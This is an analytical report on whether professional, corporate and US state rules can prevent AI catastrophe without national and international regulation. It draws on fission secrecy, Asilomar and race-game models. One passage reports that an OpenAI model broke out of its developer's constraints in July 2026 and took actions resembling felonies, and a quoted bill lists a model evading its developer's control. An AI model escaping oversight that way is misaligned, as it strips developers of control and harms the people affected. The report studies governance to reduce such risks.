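# Governing transformative AI below and above the nation state: whether professional, corporate and state-level rules can prevent a catastrophe, and what national and international rules must add

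## Levels of governance and what counts as averting a catastrophe

AI governance is the norms, company policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it comes from below the national level. Scientists agree among themselves on what to publish, companies write their own safety policies, industry bodies issue standards, and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI systems. National governments and international bodies also work on AI governance. People disagree about whether governance below the national level could prevent a catastrophe by itself and, if it could not, what national and international rules would have to add.

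The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* treats local and global rules as parts of one field, and its list of potential key actors includes AI companies, chip suppliers, standard-setting organizations, national governments and the media. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) sort the governance options into a grid and assess each one. They conclude that subnational governance helps but is not enough.

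### Transformative AI and catastrophe

Transformative AI is AI that rapidly and irreversibly changes an existing social or economic domain, such as research, the economy or warfare. This definition follows Emery-Xu and colleagues, who rate technologies by depth and breadth. Nuclear weapons were deep but narrow because they radically changed warfare but few other sectors. Early information technology had a broad but shallow effect, mildly affecting productivity across much of the economy. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect advanced AI to be both deep and broad.

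Some researchers call AI "transformative" only if it brings changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave open whether the changes must be that large. By their lower standard, AI that upsets nuclear deterrence would qualify long before anyone builds artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

For "catastrophe", American lawmakers have supplied numbers. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Under its definition, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model (one of the largest AI models) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage,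 in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives help that is not publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or its user.

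Congress has not passed the bill, and in late November 2026 Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described it as still under revision. But the two figures look fairly stable. They were already in the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared that draft with state laws and found the definitions of catastrophic risk largely aligned.

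A collapse in share prices would not count as a catastrophe, because the House of Representatives' bill excludes lost equity value from "property". Harm from the federal government's lawful activity would not count either, which is a large omission for a technology with military uses.

By "catastrophe", researchers often mean something far worse than 50 casualties. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that some people believe unsafe development could endanger humanity "on an existential scale", meaning it could cause extinction or a collapse without recovery. The world's population is about eight orders of magnitude larger than 50. The statutory threshold is useful because a court can apply it, and it serves well as a lower bound. But a regime that is good enough to prevent a catastrophe of that size may be hopeless at preventing an existential one.

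The rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Each statute sets its own threshold. Obernolte and Trahan's bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and adds duties for developers that, over 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Their June draft had set its threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. Most of the rules in dispute concern a developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Some proposals add an independent verification organization, a private auditor that the government licenses to check a developer's safety practices.

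### Who enforces the rules, and when

"Subnational" has two meanings, and people who use one often overlook the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it for firms, nonprofits and professional organizations. In American policy debate it refers to the 50 states. Scholars of international relations also write "states" when they mean countries, so "state enforcement" can mean enforcement by China in one text and by California in another.

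The question of what lower levels can do covers two kinds of rule, so this report uses one term for both and a separate term for each. A *subnational regime* is any set of rules enforced below the national government. *Non-state governance* is the part that professions, companies, industry bodies or civil society make and enforce without legal compulsion. *State law* is the law of a US state such as California. The report always calls a country a "country" or a "national government".

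The two parts differ in their penalties. Non-state governance relies on peer sanctions, which are penalties that colleagues, employees, customers or rivals can impose (lost reputation, jobs, publication or business). A state can take offenders to court and fine them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues arrange regimes in a grid by who primarily enforces them and at which stage they try to limit a technology. The stages are development (building the technology), proliferation (its spread to new holders) and deployment (its use). The table gives one example for each combination, nearly all from older technologies.

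| | Subnational | National | Supranational |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | Biologists' guidelines for recombinant DNA research, agreed at Asilomar, California, in 1975 | Biological Weapons Convention | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| **Proliferation** | Norms against publishing dangerous findings, as when a physicist held back the idea for a plutonium bomb in 1940 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Acheson-Lilienthal plan for international control of atomic energy, which failed |
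| **Deployment** | Standards of professional associations | EU AI Act | World Trade Organization rules |

The columns sort by enforcer, which is why two treaties are in the national column. National governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, but it holds because individual governments, the powerful ones above all, reward compliance and threaten violators. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find the strongest precedent for an international regime on AI in the middle cell. They call it NPT+, a non-proliferation regime combined with agreed norms of use among those who hold the technology.

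The grid has no cell for US state law. By the grid's own test, state law belongs somewhere between the first two columns, because a state can punish as a national government does, but only within a much smaller jurisdiction. State law therefore needs its own assessment, since an argument that peer sanctions are weak does not automatically apply to laws passed by California's legislature.

Intervening early in an AI system's development leaves room for later safeguards if the first ones fail. It also means watching fewer parties, because training an advanced model takes enormous computing power, while running a finished one can cost a few cents per use. But regulators who act early do not yet know what the risks are and may write the wrong rules, while those who wait may find the technology already in the hands of people they cannot reach. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Emery-Xu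 and colleagues observed in 2024 that governance concentrated on deployment, and they doubted that this could last. People who see AI as an imminent danger tend to want rules at the development stage, while people who expect mostly benefits prefer to regulate use.

### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Emery-Xu and colleagues divide the dangers into three classes. One class is accidents, the unintended consequences of developing or deploying a technology. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model broke out of the constraints its developer had set and did things nobody at OpenAI had wanted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), those actions might have amounted to a string of white-collar felonies if a human had done them.

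Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, once used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours. These included the nerve agent VX and many molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic. The researchers did not intend to poison anyone, but someone who did could run the same search just as quickly, and that would be misuse.

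Structural risks come from how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings of everyone involved. Suppose AI makes two nuclear powers less sure that their weapons would survive a first strike. Each then has more reason to launch early in a crisis. War becomes more likely, even though no system has malfunctioned and no criminal has got hold of one. A race to the bottom, in which each party lowers its safeguards because the others may do so, is also a structural risk. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who introduced this class of risk in 2019, argued that attention to accidents and misuse steers policy toward the last step in a long causal chain, through measures such as ethics guidelines for engineers or punishment for a culpable user.

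A regime can do well on one class of catastrophe and badly on another because different people are in a position to stop each one, and sometimes nobody is. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and lets customers reach it only through an online interface can refuse a customer who asks how to make a nerve agent, which is a real defense against misuse. The interface gives no protection if the model escapes its controls inside the company. Neither the interface nor internal testing changes what a rival firm or a foreign army does.

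The statutory definition of catastrophe is uneven in the same way. Its weapons clause mainly covers misuse, and its clauses on unsupervised conduct and evasion of control mainly cover accidents. It leaves out almost all structural harm because it requires a single incident involving a model doing something on the list. A developer could meet every duty based on such a definition while an arms race continued.

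### Reducing risk and averting catastrophe

A regime can reduce the risk of a catastrophe without being sufficient to avert one, so evidence that it does the first is not evidence that it does the second. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten developers each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The yearly chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent. If nine of them join a regime that cuts their individual risk to 0.1 percent and the tenth stays out, the yearly chance drops to 1 − (0.999^9 × 0.99), or about 1.9 percent.

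That regime has removed four-fifths of the danger, which is a great success by ordinary standards, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over twenty years is still about 32 percent. More than half of the remaining yearly risk comes from the one developer outside the regime. A holdout is a developer, supplier or country that, like this one, stays outside a regime and can undo its effect. Bringing the holdout in would lower the twenty-year figure to about 18 percent, which many people would still find intolerable. A regime can therefore fall short because it leaves someone out or because it requires too little of those it covers.

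No regime eliminates the risk of catastrophe, but one can reasonably be called sufficient if it would keep the risk acceptably low without help from another level, even when restraint requires large sacrifices and some parties refuse to join. How much risk is acceptable is partly a value judgment. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have auditors ask whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could pass that test and still pose considerable risk, so someone who fears extinction will want a stricter one.

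Emery-Xu and colleagues write that non-state governance mitigates some risks, and that the Asilomar conference shows how it "might avert catastrophe". But they argue that peer sanctions fail when the rewards for dangerous conduct outweigh them, as they expect with AI. They conclude that non-state governance will very likely fail in some aspects of governing transformative AI. This does not establish that relying on it must end in disaster, or that higher levels of governance would succeed. National laws do not bind other countries, and governments can cheat on treaties. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought it too soon to tell which international regime is most feasible.

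In the United States, much of the dispute between levels of government is about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A federal rule can be a floor, which leaves stricter state rules in force, or a ceiling, which overrides them.

Defenders of non-state governance argue that scientists and companies understand the technology best and can adapt faster than any legislature. At a December 2026 debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia defended the states as "laboratories of democracy", though he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for one consistent national standard. Emery-Xu and colleagues think even national standards weaken once countries race one another, and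 that some form of international governance will be needed.

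## The case for governance by scientists, companies and professional bodies

Defenders of non-state governance first argue that the people who work on a technology tend to recognize its dangers before governments do. The physicist Leo Szilard was worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms split. In 1973, biologists at a meeting heard that they could now join DNA from different organisms, and by the next morning they had voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. In both cases governments heard about the danger from scientists, and officials who first need a briefing on the technology will usually respond later than the scientists do.

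Insiders can also write rules quickly. In June 1940 one physicist with a committee seat brought American publication on nuclear fission under control within weeks, mostly by writing letters. Between 1976 and 1979 members of Congress introduced twelve bills on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) and passed none, while biologists were already working under detailed rules. Donald Fredrickson, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, preferred guidelines to statutes partly because he could revise guidelines as the science changed.

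Scientists can also cooperate across borders without waiting for a treaty. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the Pugwash Conference, a Cold War dialogue among scientists, with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other agreements. It describes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading AI scientists from China and the West, as a similar effort. Governments still had to sign the treaties, so Pugwash is better evidence that scientists can prepare an agreement than that they can replace one. But many countries have no public rules to replace. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that 94 percent of countries have no national oversight of dual-use research, which can serve harmful as well as peaceful ends.

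Researchers especially like the argument that experts can restrain the dangerous part of a field and leave the rest alone. AI researchers have tried this in small ways. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to submit impact statements with their papers, and IBM refused to pursue facial recognition. After thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that could improve the targeting of drone strikes, Google let the project lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025.

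There is a theoretical reason to expect such norms to work at least some of the time. If every developer would gladly follow a safety standard as long as the others did, the only difficulty is choosing the standard. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues think professional bodies are ideally placed to solve it, because once they publish a standard, no developer gains by departing from it.

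### What business and civil society could do

Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), of the research organization RAND, argue in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, because private firms do most of the frontier work and the technology changes faster than regulators can write rules. They reviewed the literature, interviewed people in business and civil society, and watched five tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a scenario. They identified three jobs for people outside government.

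One job for companies is to manage risk where it starts. Frontier developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk purposes could each keep a separate risk department, give staff a formal route for raising alarms, and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Smaller users could limit themselves to naming a responsible executive, listing where they use AI, sorting those uses by risk, and making sure a person can override the system on important decisions.

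Large customers, investors and insurers could also demand evidence of safety before they buy, invest or provide cover. Finally, Cibralic and colleagues suggest that employers, unions, philanthropies and community organizations could help society absorb shocks from AI by retraining workers, strengthening local resilience and giving the public credible information.

The proposal about money is the most interesting for preventing a catastrophe because it strengthens peer sanctions. A frontier developer can tolerate the disapproval of academics, but losing its insurance or its largest customer would hurt it. Cibralic and colleagues claim only that these measures are useful and feasible under existing law and market conditions, and would sometimes compensate for gaps in government action. Interviews and games are a reasonable way to test those claims, but they cannot establish that a developer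 would give up a very profitable model because an insurer objected. Evidence of that has to come from cases in which someone had something to lose.

### Keeping fission secret, 1939 and 1940

Physicists tried twice in little more than a year to keep research on nuclear fission secret, failing the first time and largely succeeding the second. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs both attempts from private papers and interviews.

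In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei. In early 1939 nobody knew whether uranium released enough neutrons for this. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York without a job, wanted physicists to keep the answer from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris, that he might later cable him about a secrecy pact. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was also working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

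By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a plan. Physicists would still send their papers to the journals, so that each author's date of discovery was on file, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Szilard's circle brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Niels Bohr went along with the plan although he doubted it would work, but the French had not agreed to it.

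Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science and thought power stations would come much sooner than bombs. He also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official US history of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a single letter that had reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the pact. Weart gives more weight to an American news service, which had wrongly reported that the French were merely confirming an American result.

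Joliot's refusal was enough to end the plan. On April 22 the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. This prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments, and official research programs followed.

Szilard kept trying, and in February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so was suitable for slowing them in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

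In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons striking the common form of uranium would produce a new element that would itself split. Turner did not realize that he had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb, which led to the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Szilard persuaded him to ask the *Physical Review* to delay the paper.

About two weeks later, the same journal printed a paper from Berkeley that described the first step of Turner's route. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just gained a committee seat at the National Research Council, was already writing to journal editors to ask that they send him papers on fission before printing them. He promised the authors that he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgment of their public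 spirit. Within weeks his committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission. The government took no part. In April an admiral had suggested that the physicists might censor themselves if they thought it necessary. When the editor of the *Physical Review* forwarded the withheld papers for publication in March 1946, his list included 18 letters, according to APS News (2024).

Breit's promise about dates was sensible, but Szilard had offered much the same in 1939. The difference in 1940 was the war. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. By June 1940 the German army was overrunning France, and American physicists who kept quiet were helping their own side. They were also free to continue the research, and many of them went on to build the bomb. The episode is strong evidence that scientists can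 keep knowledge from an enemy, but much weaker evidence that they can hold back from building a weapon their own country wants.

Withholding research can also reveal its importance. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, describes the result as of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. In the usual account, Flerov looked in 1942 for responses to the paper and found that Western journals had almost stopped printing work on fission. He inferred that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. A frontier developer that abruptly stopped publishing on one line of research might alert its rivals in the same way.

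### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

Biologists had more time than the physicists and were not under wartime pressure. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object, and Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes this case and a less encouraging one. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, wanted anyone who received his hybrid viruses to sign an agreement on precautions. The NIH adopted the idea, but some researchers did not keep to the agreement.

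The 1973 meeting alerted the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or other hosts. The eleven signatories conceded that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the technique, so the pause would delay some signatories' own research.

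The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 24 to 27, 1975. About 150 scientists attended, some 60 of them from twelve countries outside the United States. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, warned them at the start that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers discussed negligence and liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their laboratories. Fredrickson reports that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves, and the organizers then wrote through the night.

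On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to end the pause and resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement. Cohen opposed it because he had not seen its wording. James Watson, another signatory of the 1974 letter, also opposed it, as he had wanted the pause to end without such categorical restrictions.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out four levels of containment in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* and asked researchers to match the level to the estimated risk of each experiment.

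| Level | Type of experiment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms unlikely to spread differently or cause much worse disease | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or disrupts ecosystems | Gloves, negative air pressure, host organisms that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
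| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

Some experiments were too dangerous for any of these levels. Berg and his fellow organizers asked scientists not to clone toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and not to grow more than ten liters of any culture that could make a harmful product.

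Weakened hosts are probably the best argument for leaving rules to experts. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, pressed the conference to design bacteria and viruses that would die if they escaped the lab. By the next morning, a group of specialists had designed a safer virus on paper. The organizers thought such hosts could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". A legislature could have required thicker walls, but it is hard to imagine one proposing to weaken the organisms themselves.

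### Where peer restraint ended and money and law began

The Asilomar regime was purely voluntary for only about seven months. Two federal agencies, the NIH and the National Science Foundation, paid for the conference. The day after it ended, an NIH advisory committee adopted its statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines on June 23, 1976. Scientists followed them partly out of professional duty and partly because they feared losing their grants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The few private laboratories in the field had no grants to lose, so the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their regulatory powers to make them comply. Canada and several western European countries also agreed to follow the guidelines, without a treaty.

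Local law came next, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA. The city council held a packed hearing on the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Two weeks later it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required the two stricter levels of containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

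The council also referred the question to seven residents with no experience in biological research, among them a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months, heard both sides as a jury would, and unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules adapted from the NIH guidelines.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) then made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. Scientists had supplied most of the ordinance's content. The city added a fine of $200 a day for violators and allowed the health commissioner to close their laboratories. It also required each institution's safety committee to include a community member from outside the institution. The ordinance banned the most hazardous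 class of experiments, and all nine councilors voted for it.

The NIH eased its guidelines in January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had produced no harmful effects, and gave research institutions more of the responsibility for enforcing them. No epidemic has come from the work since. Fredrickson warns against judging Asilomar by the disasters that never came, and he is right, because if the danger was always small, careless biologists would probably have escaped an epidemic too. The record does support the narrower claim that scientists can notice a possible danger, stop for several months even though this sets back their own work, and write workable rules. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) uses the history of the first NIH guidelines to argue that self-regulation is feasible. The example is a good one for a mixed regime, since by then the NIH could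 withdraw a scientist's funding.

### Criticisms and replies

Berg drew up the final invitation list himself, and the participants were elite molecular biologists. On the third day Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, circulated a letter demanding public participation, but the conference did not formally discuss it. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that insulation from politics can lead experts to ignore legitimate concerns. Some participants also lacked relevant expertise. When Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled germs that could cause an epidemic, they admitted that they had too little experience.

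One reply is that a small technical meeting could reach agreement in four days, when a larger one might not have. A better reply is that others can broaden participation later. The NIH added lay members to its advisory committee after the secretary of health asked for them in 1978. Fredrickson had feared that they would not follow the science, but he came to support the change because it reduced political tension. The example of Cambridge's seven residents is also encouraging, although both improvements came from politicians rather than the profession.

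Another criticism is that professional rules don't stop people who ignore the profession. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. Emery-Xu and colleagues count gene-edited babies among the misuses that Asilomar failed to prevent. This is a little unfair to the biologists of 1975, whose rules were meant to keep microbes inside laboratories and did not address human embryos. But the case does show that peer sanctions work only on people who want their peers' approval, and that they usually come after the fact. Many scientists condemned He's work, but only after the girls were born, and it took a Chinese court to send him to prison.

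People who think a technology is too dangerous to build also object that Asilomar permitted research. Its organizers always meant the pause to be temporary, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the scientists were the most eager to end it. Defenders agree that Asilomar permitted research, but say the rules held for that reason, because biologists would not have accepted stricter ones. They add that only experiments could reveal whether the hazards were real. This argument is persuasive when a mistake stays inside one laboratory and colleagues can learn from it, but much less so if the first serious mistake could be the catastrophe.

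### The 2017 Asilomar meeting and mirror life

In January 2017, AI researchers met at the same conference center for the Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI and produced 23 principles. Emery-Xu and colleagues judge that the meeting fell short of the earlier conference it was modeled on because it adopted no concrete measures to contain risk.

The biologists had several advantages. Microbiologists already knew how to contain dangerous germs, so the conference could borrow air locks and safety cabinets. It also had a short list of suspect experiments and a funder ready to adopt its rules the next day. AI researchers in 2017 had no agreed list of dangerous experiments, and much of the leading work took place in companies that did not depend on public grants. Some frontier developers have since written safety frameworks that match safeguards to danger, much as the biologists' four levels did,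 but each company wrote its own.

The call not to create mirror life is a closer successor to the 1974 moratorium. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, and urged colleagues not to create them. Some of the group had been working toward mirror cells. They thought the capability was at least a decade away, and they wanted research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, to continue. Their request came at an earlier stage of research than Asilomar's and is stricter, since it asks researchers to give up a goal as well as take precautions. It is also fairly easy to accept, because few careers or companies depend on making a mirror bacterium. Frontier AI developers are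 much closer to their goal and have far more money at stake.

### Two conditions for success

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that non-state governance works best when people in the field agree on what the rules are for, and when other motives, such as profit or security, do not outweigh the threat of social sanctions.

The biologists of 1975 met both conditions. Nearly all of them wanted the research to continue safely, and the new technique had no practical application yet, so they had little profit to lose. In 1940 the American physicists agreed that Germany should not get their results, and national security gave them a further reason to withhold them. In 1939 Joliot was as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard was, but he doubted that secrecy would work, and he stood to lose research money and credit for publishing first.

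Peer sanctions may also be getting stronger. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck complained that scientists disavowed colleagues who worked for the military only "rather softly", and went on treating them as friends. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such pressure to become easier to organize as social networks draw professions closer together, provided the profession can agree on what it wants. But they expect non-state governance to do best where a technology has modest security implications, or where political leaders pay it little attention.

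## The argument that peer pressure is too weak for transformative AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that peer pressure can govern transformative AI. They give their reasons in several places, and together these make one argument:

1. Professions, companies and industry bodies enforce their rules through peer sanctions.
2. Peer sanctions work only if the field broadly agrees on the rules, and they hurt only people who value their peers' esteem.
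3. Transformative AI offers profit and power that outweigh such sanctions.
4. A single defection may put the defector so far ahead that nobody can retaliate, so the threat of retaliation does not deter it.

This is why they expect non-state governance to fall short with transformative AI, though they think it suits modest advances such as more accurate facial recognition.

Non-state regimes depend on peer sanctions by definition, and Asilomar showed how much they need agreement within the field. That agreement may become harder to reach over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a company unsure whether it will win a race has a reason to accept rules that limit the race. Once it expects to win, it will want weaker rules, or rules that keep others out.

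Emery-Xu and colleagues use a case from 1914 to support the claim that large rewards overwhelm peer pressure. On May Day, workers in Vienna marched for peace, bread and freedom. Three months later, many of the same people marched again, shouting that all Serbs must die. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect professionals to side with their own countries in the same way when international tension rises. They also note that Microsoft and Google dismissed members of their AI ethics teams as competition over AI intensified, although the timing alone does not show that competition was the reason.

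The claim about a decisive defection matters most because, if it is right, peer pressure would fail even in a profession that agreed on its rules and was willing to punish violations. Rivals who meet repeatedly can cooperate because each can retaliate later if the other defects. With transformative AI, as with nuclear weapons before anyone had them, the first defection might leave the others unable to retaliate. Emery-Xu and colleagues make this argument about countries, but it also applies to companies if one company could gain a large enough lead to prevent retaliation.

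### When norms are enough

In a coordination game, such as two developers choosing a common format for reporting dangerous incidents, a published standard is enough. Failing to agree would be wasteful, and Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to running two Internets in parallel.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. If skipping six months of safety tests wins customers from a careful rival and avoids losing them to a careless one, both developers will skip the tests. Publishing a standard does not change these incentives. Someone has to impose penalties that outweigh the gains from defecting, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that this will require powerful countries or international bodies.

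Peers could also do it if they could impose a large enough cost. A developer that weighs only costs and gains will comply when

chance of detection × cost of the sanction ≥ gain from defecting.

If a developer expects to earn $10 billion by breaking the rules and releasing a model early, and its peers have a one-in-four chance of finding out, the sanction must cost it at least $40 billion to deter it. A professional association that can only expel members cannot impose a sanction close to that size. A smaller sanction is enough for a developer whose leaders would be ashamed to break the rules, because their shame lowers the gain.

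### How a decisive defection changes the calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Two developers choose in each round whether to hold back or to race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. Each holds back until the other races, and then races forever. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round, so a patient developer has a δ close to 1.

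Holding back forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 0.5.

A moderately patient developer will therefore hold back without outside enforcement. No threat of further racing could reduce the patience required, because a developer can always guarantee itself a payoff of 1 per round by racing.

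Now suppose that a defection has a 25 percent chance of bringing a permanent win worth 5 a round. If it fails, both developers race as before. The defector's average payoff in later rounds rises from 1 to 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2, and the condition becomes

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 2δ = 5 − 3δ, so δ ≥ 2/3.

With a 50 percent chance of a permanent win, the average later payoff is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3:

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 3δ = 5 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1.

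No discount factor below 1 can meet this condition. The defector gains an extra 2 at the start and then expects 3 a round, the same as under restraint. Even a very patient player therefore has no expected later loss to weigh against the initial gain.

Peer sanctions can close a small gap of this kind. With δ at 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and the 50 percent gamble is worth 32, so a sanction that lowers the gamble's expected value by 2 would be enough. But a winner may be too powerful to punish, and then the sanction falls only on defectors who fail. Even if the others could take everything from a failed defector, a permanent win is worth 50, so the gamble is worth 50 times the chance of winning. When that chance is above 60 percent, the gamble is worth more than 30, and no financial penalty deters it, whether peers or a court impose it.

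The argument depends heavily on how decisive a lead would be, which nobody knows. Emery-Xu and colleagues observed in 2024 that rivals often replicated an AI achievement within months or less. That suggests any single defection is unlikely to bring a permanent win. They warn that this may change if AI systems start producing discoveries that build on one another. The argument that peer pressure is too weak therefore relies on a forecast about the technology, and anyone who expects rivals to keep catching up has good reason to reject it.

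### Rivals, information and risk

Formal models of technology races show how strong the temptation to cut safety could be without enforcement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team also has some "enmity" toward the others, ranging from 0, where it does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

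The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas when capability varies between 0 and 2, so abandoning all safety is worth half the full range of capability.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
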